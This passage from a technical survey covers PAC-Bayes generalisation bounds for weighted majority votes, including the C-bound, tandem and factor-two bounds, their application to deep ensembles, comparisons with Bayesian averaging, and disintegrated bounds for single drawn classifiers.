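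risk of the vote ≤ ( T(Q) − 2μ·R(Q) + μ² ) / (½ − μ)²

Setting μ = 0 recovers the tandem bound. The best choice of μ gives

risk of the vote ≤ V / ( V + (½ − R(Q))² ), where V = T(Q) − R(Q)²

V is the variance of W. This is the C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced to PAC-Bayes theory in 2006. They derived it from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to bound the probability that it exceeds its mean by a given amount. Here the amount is ½ − R(Q), so the average error must be below one half. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues developed the theory for two classes in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), and Laviolette and colleagues later extended the bound to more than two classes.

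In the example, V is 0.475% and the C-bound is 2.3% if the members are independent, compared with 4.75% and 19% if they are identical. The C-bound improves much more than the tandem bound as the ensemble grows. With 100 independent members, the C-bound falls to 0.23%, while the tandem bound is still 1.2%. The C-bound can also be small when the members are weak. If 40% of the weight is wrong on each example, the vote is always right and V and the C-bound are both zero, but the factor-two bound is 80%.

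Even so, the bound of 2.3% is far above the true error of 0.006%. Germain and colleagues proved that the C-bound cannot be improved using only R(Q) and T(Q), provided it is no higher than the factor-two bound, because some distribution of W with the same mean and variance reaches it exactly. In the example, that distribution has half of the weight wrong on 2.3% of inputs and 3.9% of the weight wrong on each of the others. R(Q) and T(Q) are the same for this distribution as for the true one, so getting closer to 0.006% requires more information about W.

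The binomial bound, which goes back to Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon (2009) and Lacasse and colleagues (2010), uses more information about the members' errors. It draws N members from the weights and computes the probability that at least half of them are wrong. Where W ≥ ½, this probability is at least one half, so the vote's risk is at most twice the probability's average over all examples. For the independent members and N = 100, this gives about 0.012%. But the factor of two never disappears, and Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* that the KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound is multiplied by N. This term adds nothing if the weights stay at the prior, but it adds a lot if they move far from it.

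### When pairs help

The table gives the three main bounds for four ensembles of ten members, each with 5% error. Disagreement, D, is the probability that two members drawn at random according to their voting weights give different labels.

| How the mistakes fall | Disagreement | Tandem loss | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | C-bound | True vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two members wrong together | 9.0% | 0.50% | 10% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
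| Independent | 8.6% | 0.73% | 10% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.006% |
| Two blocks of five, never wrong together | 5.0% | 2.50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All members identical | 0% | 5.00% | 10% | 20% | 19% | 5% |

With two classes, members disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. For a given example this has probability 2W(1 − W), and averaging over examples gives

T(Q) = R(Q) − D/2

So 4·T(Q) is at most 2·R(Q) exactly when D is at least R(Q). Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, combine this with earlier results to rank all three bounds when the average error is below one half. If disagreement is at least as large as the average error, the C-bound is the lowest, then the tandem bound, then the factor-two bound. Otherwise the factor-two bound is the lowest, then the C-bound, then the tandem bound. When disagreement equals the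 average error, all three bounds are equal, as in the third row.

The C-bound is thus never above the tandem bound. Zantedeschi and colleagues attach a condition to this, but the proof by Masegosa and colleagues needs only an average error below one half, because the difference between the two bounds reduces to a square. With more than two classes, the rule about disagreement needs care because two members can disagree when both are wrong, which raises D without improving the vote. Checking whether the tandem loss is at most half the average error works for any number of classes.

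The members' accuracy limits how much they can disagree. Germain and colleagues show that D is at most 2·R(Q)·(1 − R(Q)), which is 9.5% for members with 5% error. These members therefore need a little over half of the largest possible disagreement before the second-order bounds help.

Disagreement can be measured without labels, so in two-class tasks Masegosa and colleagues rewrite the tandem bound as 4·R(Q) − 2D and estimate the disagreement D from unlabelled data. This takes a lot of data because D is usually large compared with the tandem loss, and estimates of large probabilities converge slowly. Their rule of thumb is that the number of unlabelled examples should exceed the square of the number of labelled ones, which means over a million unlabelled examples for 1,000 labelled ones.

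Germain and colleagues tested how well these quantities track the vote's error. They ran AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote one member at a time, on several two-class datasets and measured everything on separate test data. Individually, the average error, the variance and the disagreement showed no clear correlation with the vote's error, while the C-bound had an almost linear relation to it. This supports the C-bound as an indicator, but the values came from test data, so they don't include the looseness that a guarantee would add.

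### Turning the inequalities into guarantees

R(Q) and T(Q) are averages over the unknown data distribution. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to T(Q) if we treat each pair of members as a single model that is wrong when both members are wrong. The prior for a pair is the product of the members' priors, and the posterior is the product of their voting weights. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the KL divergence between the pair's posterior and prior is 2·KL(Q‖P).

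The kl form of the theorem then limits T(Q), and multiplying by four limits the vote's risk. For choosing the weights, Masegosa and colleagues use a looser formula that is easier to minimise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for all weightings Q and all λ between 0 and 2 simultaneously,

risk of the vote ≤ 4·[ T̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + ( 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/2)·n ) ]

T̂(Q) is the tandem loss measured on the n examples. A small λ keeps the first term close to the measured loss but makes the second term large, and the best λ has a closed-form formula. The inequality holds for every λ at once, so λ can be chosen after seeing the data without weakening the guarantee. Seldin gives the same bound in his 2025 lecture notes, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) applies it to neural networks.

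Suppose the ten independent members have equal weights, the prior is uniform, and on 10,000 fresh examples the average error is 5% and the tandem loss is 0.725%. With δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the formula bounds the vote's error at 4.7%. Inverting the kl lowers this bound to 4.5%, while the factor-two bound, also computed by inverting the kl, is 11.9%. If the KL divergence were 2.3 nats, its largest possible value, and the tandem loss stayed the same, the 4.5% bound would rise only to 5.0%.

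To use the shifted version, Wu and colleagues also need a limit on R(Q). For μ between 0 and ½ the average error enters with a minus sign, so the limit has to be a lower one. Their bound is

risk of the vote ≤ 1/(½ − μ)² · [ T̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + ( 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/2)·n ) − 2μ·( (1 − γ/2)·R̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / (γn) ) + μ² ]

The bound holds simultaneously for all Q, all μ in this range, all λ between 0 and 2 and all positive γ. The 4 in the logarithms comes from bounding two quantities instead of one. For negative μ, which helps when members often err together, an upper bound on R(Q) replaces the lower one.

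In the example, with kl inversions for both quantities, the best μ gives a bound of 4.4%. The C-bound's advantage over the tandem bound shrinks from 0.6 percentage points when R(Q) and T(Q) are known exactly to about 0.1 after estimation. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the shifted bound was about as tight as the tandem bound on random forests (ensembles of decision trees) and usually tighter on ensembles that mixed different kinds of classifier.

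The shifted form avoids the C-bound's denominator, which contains quantities that have to be estimated. Viallard and colleagues nevertheless minimised three PAC-Bayes versions of the C-bound directly by gradient descent on two-class tasks and got nonvacuous guarantees. They warn that the simplest version fails for small samples when the average error is close to one half. With 1,000 examples, members that are wrong 45% of the time, and zero KL divergence, the square-root form adds six percentage points to the average error, which takes it above one half, where the C-bound gives no guarantee. The C-bound looks best in theory when the members are weak, but that is also when it needs the most data.

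All of these bounds are far looser than the bound from testing the vote directly on fresh examples, when that is possible. If the equal weights were fixed in advance, the vote would be a single fixed classifier, and one mistake on the 10,000 fresh examples would give a held-out bound of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the tandem bound. Bounding the vote's error through pairs of members is useful when the same examples are used both to choose the weights and to compute the guarantee, or when no example is fresh for every member.

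Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the data. With 100 trees, nearly every example has been used to train at least one of them, so the trees have no common test set. Each tree can still be tested on the examples it didn't train on, and each pair of trees on the examples neither trained on. The size of the smallest of these pairwise test sets, roughly a ninth of the data, then replaces n in the tandem bound.

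This smaller sample often cancels the benefit of using pairs. Masegosa and colleagues compared the bounds on forests of 100 equally weighted trees. The tandem bound was the tightest on 2 of 7 two-class datasets and 3 of 10 datasets with more classes, and the factor-two bound was the tightest on the rest. The tandem bound did better only when disagreement was considerably larger than the average error.

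### How minimising a bound sets the weights

The factor-two bound is often the lower number, but it is a poor guide for choosing weights. The average error is a plain weighted sum of the members' errors, so shifting weight from a worse member to a better one always reduces it. The sum is smallest when the best member has all the weight. Only the KL term resists, and for ten members it can never exceed 2.3 nats. For a fixed λ, the weights that minimise the PAC-Bayes bound on the average error are

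Q(h) proportional to P(h)·e^(−λ·m(h))

where m(h) is the number of mistakes that member h makes on the n examples.

If one of the ten independent members improves from 5% error to 4%, it makes 100 fewer mistakes than each of the others on 10,000 examples. The best λ is about 0.2, so every other member's weight is smaller by a factor of about e^20, and the ensemble is in effect a single network. Compared with equal weights, these weights lower the factor-two bound from 9.8% to 8%, ignoring the sampling terms, but raise the true error from about 0.006% to 4%.

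The tandem loss behaves differently because it is quadratic in the weights. Giving a member more weight raises the loss in proportion to how often that member and another drawn from the current weights are both wrong. A member with most of the weight is mostly paired with itself, and in those pairs each of its mistakes counts as a joint error. Putting all the weight on the improved member gives a tandem bound of 16%. The weights that minimise the tandem loss give the improved member about 13% of the weight and each of the others a little under 10%, for a bound of 2.8%.

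Masegosa and colleagues minimised both bounds for random forests. Minimising the factor-two bound put all of the weight on a few top trees and considerably increased the test error on every dataset. The bound could fall while the test error rose because it had been very loose for the original forest, and it fell by more than the tandem bound did. Minimising the tandem bound spread the weight over many trees. It did not harm the test error, and in some cases it reduced it.

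Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ensembles of five kinds of classifier, including nearest neighbours and logistic regression, whose members differ more in quality. Minimising the factor-two bound gave almost the same results as picking the best single classifier, helping on some datasets and hurting on others. The second-order bounds almost always improved on equal weights. Another variant, which bounds the shifted tandem loss directly, often found better weights for random forests but gave looser guarantees. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) traces that looseness to how the variant estimates variance, and replaces this step to get bounds competitive with the tandem bound and sometimes better.

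Minimising a second-order bound does not always preserve enough diversity. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained votes to separate two interlocking half-circles of points, using up to 128 decision stumps, each of which compares one coordinate with a threshold. The stumps are weak, but some weighting of them separates the classes perfectly. Minimising the tandem bound or the C-bound selected a small subset of stumps that could not do this. Minimising the binomial bound with N = 100 produced a good vote but a loose guarantee for it. Zantedeschi and colleagues instead draw the voting weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so that the theorem applies to whole votes. Among the bounds based on averages of W, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues still recommend minimising the C-bound when members are diverse enough (*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, 2026).

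## Guarantees computed for trained deep ensembles

Most of the evidence on the vote bounds comes from random forests and other small classifiers. Hauptvogel and Igel computed the tandem bound for ensembles of much larger networks, some with over a hundred layers, and measured the ensembles' accuracy on fresh data.

### The experiment

The experiments used four classification datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. IMDB contains film reviews, sorted into positive and negative. EyePACS contains photographs of retinas, sorted by whether diabetic eye disease threatens the patient's sight. The image networks were ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, and WRN28-10, a ResNet with fewer but much wider layers. A small network with convolutional and recurrent layers classified the reviews.

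For each setting, Hauptvogel and Igel trained 30 networks on the CIFAR datasets, 50 on IMDB and 10 on EyePACS, each starting from different random weights. They drew ensembles of various sizes from each pool, five per size, and averaged the results. They also saved checkpoints, copies of a network at intermediate points of its training, and used them as extra ensemble members. With five checkpoints per run, 24 runs give 120 members without additional training.

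The weights have to be chosen using examples that no member trained on. Hauptvogel and Igel therefore split each test set in half at random, chose the weights that minimise the tandem bound on one half, and measured accuracy on the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two accuracies. For the CIFAR datasets, each half has 5,000 images. Choosing the weights takes almost no time compared with training, because each member has only one weight.

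Hauptvogel and Igel list guaranteed accuracies. The table below converts them to upper bounds on the error for ensembles that include the checkpoints, with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the Hoeffding bound for a fixed classifier with the measured error on the same number of fresh examples.

| Data and network | Fresh examples | Tandem bound, equal weights | Tandem bound, optimised weights | Measured error of the vote | Held-out bound |
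|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small network | 12,500 | 42.4% | 40.6% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 5,000 | 57.5% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 5,000 | 44.1% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28-10 | 5,000 | 20.6% | 16.7% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 5,000 | 100% | 87.3% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN28-10 | 5,000 | 82.8% | 72.3% | 17.1% | 18.8% |
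| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 21,335 | 31.4% | 30.5% | 8.8% | 9.6% |

All the bounds with optimised weights are nonvacuous, but they are three to five times the measured error. The EyePACS bound of 30.5% also fails the stricter test, because it does not show that the ensemble beats a rule that declares every eye safe. That rule has an error of 19.2%, the share of test images that show sight-threatening disease. The held-out bound of 9.6% does show that the ensemble beats this rule.

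The guarantee covers the majority vote, but practitioners usually average the members' probabilities. For the ensembles in the table, the measured accuracy of the two methods differs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The difference can be larger for small ensembles. When Hauptvogel and Igel limited total training on CIFAR-100 to 300 passes through the data, a ResNet110 ensemble reached 74.9% accuracy by averaging and 72.8% by voting.

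### What the optimised weights contribute

Optimising the weights lowers the ResNet20 bound from 57.5% to 25.7%, mostly by discarding bad members, since equal weighting gives checkpoints from early in training as much influence as finished networks. In another experiment, Hauptvogel and Igel shared a budget of 1,500 passes among the networks and used only the final version of each. The ResNet20 bound was 28.2% with either weighting, and the ResNet110 bound on CIFAR-10 was 20.1% with equal weights and 20.0% with optimised ones. In this experiment, optimising the weights changed the bound by less than one percentage point on every CIFAR task.

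For ordinary ensembles of final networks, measured accuracy with optimised weights was also within 0.1 points of accuracy with equal weights, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement.

Optimising the weights helps when some ensemble members are bad and nobody knows which. On CIFAR-100, adding all the checkpoints to the ResNet110 ensemble with equal weights lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0%, and optimising the weights brought it back to 79.3%. The effect was clearest on IMDB, with a learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts. An ensemble of eight final networks had an accuracy of 74.1%, and adding the earlier snapshots with optimised weights raised it to 87.4%. The weighting therefore serves the same purpose as early stopping, which uses held-out data to decide when to end training.

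As with random forests, minimising the factor-two bound put nearly all the weight on one member, while minimising the tandem bound spread the weight over checkpoints from many runs.

### Where the gap comes from

For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds the measured error by 19.5 percentage points. Hauptvogel and Igel do not list the tandem loss, but it can be estimated by solving the kl inversion for the loss that would give this bound. If the prior is uniform over the 120 members and the optimised weights lie mostly on the 24 final networks, the KL divergence is about ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and the tandem loss on the 5,000 images is about 4.85%.

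The gap between the limit and the measured error of 6.2% has three parts. Four times the tandem loss is 19.4%, which is 13.2 points above the measured error. Estimating the tandem loss from only 5,000 images raises the limit to 24.6%, and choosing the weights on those images raises it to 25.7%. The last increase would be 2.8 points instead of 1.1 if all the weight were on a single member, the most extreme choice.

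About two thirds of the gap comes from the factor-four inequality. More fresh images would shrink the other two parts, but the bound for these members and weights would not fall below about 19.4%.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, had reached a similar view of the factor of four by measuring both sides of the inequality on test data. They call it "quite loose" for ensembles of four networks. They also tried a factor of one, which does not give a valid bound in general, to suggest that smaller factors may be possible under additional assumptions. Their theory gives a condition under which an ensemble must beat its best member. Because of the factor of four, none of their majority votes met this condition, although each one beat its best member.

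### Cheaper guarantees for the same ensemble

If the ResNet20 ensemble is fixed before anyone looks at the 5,000 fresh images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error at 7.9%, and the sharper binomial tail bound gives about 6.8%. Both are far below 25.7%, and both also apply when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, because they depend only on the number of mistakes the finished ensemble makes.

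The held-out bound requires images that were not used to choose the weights. Hauptvogel and Igel measured accuracy on such images, a half of the test set, so they could have computed a held-out bound as well. The tandem bound is useful when no such examples can be set aside.

Even then, simpler bounds can be lower. Suppose a developer only chooses which of the 120 members to keep and gives those equal votes. There are 2^120 such ensembles, and the logarithm of that number is 83 nats. The union bound covers all of them at once, so the developer may use the 5,000 images to choose among them. If the chosen ensemble errs on 6.2% of the images, the kl inversion limits its risk to 11.7%, less than half the tandem bound. Requiring equal votes should reduce accuracy very little here, because equal weights on the 24 final networks gave the same 93.8% accuracy as the optimised weights.

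The factor-two bound would probably have been lower too. A single ResNet20 in this experiment has an error of about 8.2%. If that is close to the weighted average, and the KL divergence is again 1.6 nats, the factor-two bound is about 20%. For IMDB the same calculation gives about 32%, against 40.6% from the tandem bound. The factor-two bound is also lower in the other five rows of the table.

The reason is that the members make many of the same mistakes. For ResNet20, a tandem loss of 4.85% and an average error of 8.2% mean that when one member is wrong, a second is also wrong about 59% of the time. The tandem bound is the tighter one only when this figure is below 50%. Networks with the same architecture and training data seem to misclassify many of the same images, even when they start from different random weights.

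Despite these calculations, the tandem loss can still serve as a training objective. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all weightings at once, so a developer can choose the weights by minimising the tandem bound and then certify the resulting ensemble with the factor-two bound. To report the lower of the two bounds, the developer only needs to compute each with δ/2 in place of δ.

### Training the members on the bound

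One could train the networks to make different mistakes instead of weighting them after training. The cross-entropy loss is a convenient starting point because it is convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction never exceeds the members' average loss, with no factor of two needed (*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, 2025).

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, sharpened this inequality by subtracting a variance term:

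loss of the averaged prediction ≤ average loss of the members − V

V averages a scaled variance over the data distribution. For each example, this is the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the correct label, divided by twice the square of the largest probability that any model in the class could give it. V is zero when all members agree and grows as they differ. Estimating both terms on the training sample and adding a KL term gives an objective for training all the members together.

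Masegosa tested this on small networks with 20 hidden units. All ensemble members started from the same weights and were trained on the same batches, so they would have remained identical without the variance term. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ensembles had a lower test cross-entropy than a single network.

Ortega and colleagues extended the idea to other losses and larger networks. For the error rate, their inequality is equivalent to the tandem bound. Its diversity term is the average of W(1 − W) over the data, where W is the total weight of the members that misclassify an example. Subtracting this term from the average error gives the tandem loss. They compared joint and independent training on ensembles of four networks. Joint training made ensembles of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, more diverse and more accurate, but with ResNet20 it barely increased diversity, and test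 results were similar or worse.

Ortega and colleagues explain the difference by how well the networks fit the training data. ResNet20 makes almost no errors on that data, so the members' average loss there is close to zero. The diversity term can never exceed that average, so it is also close to zero, and making the networks differ barely improves the objective. The same networks still disagree on new images. The tandem loss has to be computed on fresh examples, because on the training images it would be near zero and would not reveal the members' shared mistakes.

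The guarantee no longer holds when the ensemble members are trained jointly. Hauptvogel and Igel explain that the members are then no longer independent of the data used to compute the bound. This is correct for the tandem bound as they use it, because the prior is defined over a list of already trained networks, and it depends on the data if training changes those networks.

The theorem can apply to trained members if the prior covers all possible weight settings, and Masegosa states the ensemble bound in this form. But the KL divergence then includes the information needed to describe entire networks. For networks with 1.2 million 32-bit weights and a uniform prior, it is about 26.6 million nats, minus a few that depend on the number of members. Ortega and colleagues instead represent each member by a very narrow Gaussian, and the divergence grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow.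 Their training objective omits this part because it is constant, which does not change the networks that training finds but removes the term that makes the bound vacuous.

Another problem with the cross-entropy versions is that they contain a term that depends on the unknown data distribution. Masegosa notes that replacing this term with a computable bound requires strong assumptions and is practical only for very simple models.

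### Bagging instead of held-out data

Bagging trains each member on its own random resample of the training data, as in a random forest. The examples in neither member's resample can then serve as a test set for that pair. With resamples as large as the original training set, these are about 13.5% of the data, or 6,800 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images. That is more than the 5,000 images in half of the test set, so a developer could compute the tandem bound without setting any data aside.

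Bagging trains each network on fewer distinct examples. When Hauptvogel and Igel repeated their experiments with bagging, both accuracy and the guarantees became worse.

| Data and network | Accuracy of the average, full data | Accuracy of the average, bagging | Tandem bound, full data | Tandem bound, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 93.8% | 92.9% | 25.7% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28-10 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
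| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 79.3% | 77.1% | 87.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN28-10 | 82.9% | 81.2% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 91.2% | 89.6% | 30.5% | 36.2% |

Bagging works well for decision trees, which change a lot when the training sample changes. Neural networks already differ because of their random starting weights and the random order of their training data, so the extra variety from bagging does not make up for the examples each network misses.

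The comparison is somewhat unfair to bagging, because the ensembles trained on full data also used half of the test set to choose their weights, and a competing method could have trained on those examples. Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge this and suggest that their setting suits cases where additional labelled data become available only after training, for example when a hospital adapts a model trained by someone else. The held-out bound is then a direct alternative to the tandem bound, and a developer could use some of the new examples to choose the weights and keep the rest for the guarantee.

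### Does Bayesian averaging make a better ensemble?

Bayesian statistics weights networks differently. It starts from a prior over the parameters and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Unlike in PAC-Bayes, Bayes' rule determines this posterior. It then averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by their posterior probability. In practice, one averages the predictions of a few networks drawn from an approximate posterior.

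Masegosa argues that this is the wrong target for prediction. The Bayesian posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes bound on the members' average log loss, as Germain et al. showed in 2016. Like the factor-two bound, that average is lowest when the best single model has all the weight. As the data grow, the KL term matters less and the posterior concentrates on that model.

Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads half the time, but the only available models are A, which gives heads a probability of 0.8, and B, which gives it 0.3. The expected log loss is 0.916 nats for A and 0.780 for B. With equal prior weights, the posterior odds in favour of B after 1,000 flips with 500 heads are about e^136 to one. But a mixture with 40% of the weight on A and 60% on B gives heads a probability of exactly one half and has a log loss of 0.693, the lowest possible. Bayesian averaging moves away from this mixture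 as evidence accumulates.

The example works only because neither model is correct. If one of them were the true distribution, concentrating on it would be optimal. Hauptvogel and Igel quote Domingos, who wrote in 2000 that, given the "correct" model space and prior, no other approach can consistently achieve lower error rates than Bayesian model averaging. The dispute is about how far real networks are from meeting this condition, and whether the limit of unlimited data is relevant to them.

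Hauptvogel and Igel base the claim of concentration on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian around the best-fitting parameters. One condition is that different parameters give different predictions. Neural networks do not meet it, since reordering their hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. A posterior spread over networks that predict differently would help the Bayesian case, but reordering alone does not, because reordered copies of a network make the same mistakes.

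Defenders of Bayesian averaging argue that realistic posteriors are like this. Wilson and Izmailov proposed in 2020 that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average, since each network settles at a different peak of the posterior. On this view, the success of deep ensembles supports Bayesian averaging. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* argues that deep ensembles exploit the posterior's many peaks and outperform methods that fit a single simple distribution, but do not converge to the true posterior as members are added. Methods that do converge have not beaten ordinary ensembles, possibly because the posterior has so many peaks to explore.

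The two sides also have partly different aims. Wilson and Izmailov want an accurate predictive distribution, including good uncertainty estimates, and an ensemble can have a low error rate without one. Hauptvogel and Igel accept that Bayesian averaging can improve uncertainty estimates and usually beats a single network, but they object to presenting it as the best way to choose and weight members for accuracy. They mention one consistent Bayesian alternative, putting the posterior over whole ensembles, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

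Their measurements show no accuracy advantage for Bayesian methods. Ordinary ensembles with equal weights matched or slightly exceeded the published Bayesian results in all seven settings. The differences were 0.3 percentage points or less, except for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary ensemble reached 79.4% and the Bayesian one 78.1%. But the ordinary ensembles usually had more members (24 against 10 in that case). The Bayesian figures came from other groups' papers, and at least some of those groups started with better single networks, which favours the Bayesian methods in this comparison.

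To equalise training compute, Hauptvogel and Igel limited the ordinary ensemble to the same total number of training passes as the Bayesian method. With ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble then reached 93.7% accuracy, against 93.6% for the Bayesian ensemble. They chose the number of networks sharing this budget from test results, so the 0.1-point difference is not evidence that the ordinary ensemble is better. The two appear to perform about equally, and ordinary ensembles are easier to train because each network can run on a separate machine.

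### Votes over perturbed copies of one network

Some recent guarantees for majority votes apply to something other than a deep ensemble. For example, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error of a vote over copies of a single network, with Gaussian noise added to both the weights and the input. Adding noise to the input is a standard way to certify that small deliberate changes to an image cannot alter its predicted label. The bound still holds when an adversary changes each input by up to a certain distance.

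The proof requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes the network's outputs by less than an eighth of a chosen margin γ. With m training examples, the vote's risk is then at most

(share of training examples on which the vote is wrong or wins by less than γ) + 4·√( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

The factor of four outside the square root makes the bound loose. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, the bound is better than chance on a two-class task only if the KL divergence is below about 770 nats. The smallest divergence that Dziugaite and Roy obtained for their MNIST networks was 5,144. Jin and colleagues also express the bound through the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, but only up to an unspecified constant, so this version gives no numerical guarantee. They use it mainly to justify penalising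 large spectral norms in training, which improved certified robustness in their experiments.

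## Guarantees for one fixed vote, without added randomness

A Gibbs classifier may give the same input different labels on different occasions, which makes it unsuitable for many uses. Bastian and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs one reproducible answer. Leblanc and Germain add that random predictions make it harder to see how a decision was made, which matters when fairness is in question. The factor-two, tandem and C-bounds cover a fixed vote, but they are computed from the errors of single members or pairs, which makes them looser. For the ResNet20 ensemble on CIFAR-10, a bound computed from the vote's own mistakes would start from 6.2% instead of 19.4%.

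A held-out bound already works this way, but not when the same examples choose the voting weights and certify the result.

### Randomising over whole votes

Zantedeschi and colleagues apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to complete votes instead of single members. Each draw from their posterior is a list of nonnegative voting weights θ that sum to 1, and all the members vote with those weights. The inequality is unchanged, but Q and P are now distributions over lists of weights, and R(Q) is the average risk of the votes drawn from Q. The bound has no factor of two or four. The predictor, called the stochastic majority vote, is still random because it draws new weights for every prediction.

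For Q and P, Zantedeschi and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of M positive numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter α_j for each member, and its density is proportional to

θ₁^(α₁−1) · θ₂^(α₂−1) · … · θ_M^(α_M−1)

The average weight of member j is α_j divided by the sum of all the parameters. If every α_j is 1, all lists of weights are equally likely. Multiplying all the parameters by ten leaves the average weights unchanged but keeps the drawn weights much closer to them.

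With two classes, the error of the stochastic vote has an exact formula. For a given example, let A be the sum of the parameters of the members that are right, and B the sum for those that are wrong. The total wrong weight W then follows a Beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two numbers, because adding up entries of a Dirichlet list gives another Dirichlet list. The vote errs when W is at least ½, which has probability

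I(A, B) = the regularised incomplete beta function at ½

Software libraries compute this function, and it changes smoothly with the α_j, so gradient descent can minimise the bound directly, without a substitute for the error count. With more than two classes, the formula gives only an upper limit.

Suppose three of ten members are wrong on some example. The drawn vote is then wrong 9.0% of the time if every α_j is 1, and about once in 43,000 draws if every α_j is 10. The KL divergence of the more concentrated posterior, with every α_j equal to 10, from the uniform prior is 7.0 nats.

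The penalty rises with the size of the ensemble. For 100 members, the penalty for the same change is 76 nats, while the KL divergence of ordinary voting weights from a uniform prior over 100 members never exceeds 4.6. Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the penalty does not account for redundancy, so it is the same for a hundred near-copies of one classifier as for a hundred different ones.

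They also give a guarantee for the fixed vote that uses the average weights. Whenever that vote is wrong, B is at least A, so a randomly drawn vote is wrong at least half the time. The fixed vote's risk is therefore at most 2·R(Q). This bound has a factor of two again, but the factor now multiplies the error of votes, which is usually much lower than the error of members.

### A guarantee for a single draw

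Another way to remove the randomness is to draw one classifier h from the posterior, keep it for every prediction, and prove a bound for that h. Researchers call such results disintegrated bounds. Catoni, and separately Blanchard and Fleuret, introduced them in 2007. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, proved a general version, which implies that with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h,

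kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The proof is shorter than that of the ordinary theorem because it omits the step with Jensen's inequality, which restricted that theorem to averages over Q. Let Δ(h) again be n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). The average of e^Δ(h) · P(h)/Q(h) when we draw h from Q equals the average of e^Δ(h) when we draw h from P, which is at most 2√n by Maurer's result. Applying Markov's inequality directly to e^Δ(h) · P(h)/Q(h) then gives the bound.

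The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q, so for a typical draw this log ratio is close to the KL divergence. If Q and P are Gaussians with the same variances, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), which is 100 nats for a divergence of 5,000 nats. In the earlier worked example, with 60,000 training examples and 3% training error, the bound for one drawn network would typically be within a few tenths of a percentage point of the 15.4% bound for the Gibbs classifier.

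The guarantee is weaker because δ now includes the risk of an unlucky draw, and because the inequality holds only for the posterior that a fixed training procedure returns, not for all posteriors at once. Drawing 100 classifiers and keeping the best one requires using δ/100 for each draw, which adds only 4.6 nats to ln(1/δ).

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replaced the log-density ratio with the Rényi divergence

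D_λ(Q‖P) = ln( average of (Q(h)/P(h))^λ under P ) / (λ − 1), for λ > 1

The Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence and approaches it as λ falls to 1. For two Gaussians with equal variances and λ = 2, it is exactly twice the KL divergence, which raises the bound in the worked example from 15.4% to 23.4%.

The Rényi bound is looser than the log-ratio bound, but it makes training more stable. The log-density ratio depends on the particular draw, so it fluctuates from one training step to the next. Viallard and colleagues trained neural networks with far more weights than examples, using priors learned from separate data. On the easiest of their three tasks, with one choice of noise level and learning rate, training on the log-ratio bound gave a certificate of 25.4% and training on the Rényi bound gave 1.1%. With a smaller learning rate, the log-ratio certificate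 fell to 1.9%. On the hardest task, with the original noise level and learning rate, the certificates were 68.8% for the log-ratio bound and 30.2% for the Rényi bound, although test errors were close to 29% for both.

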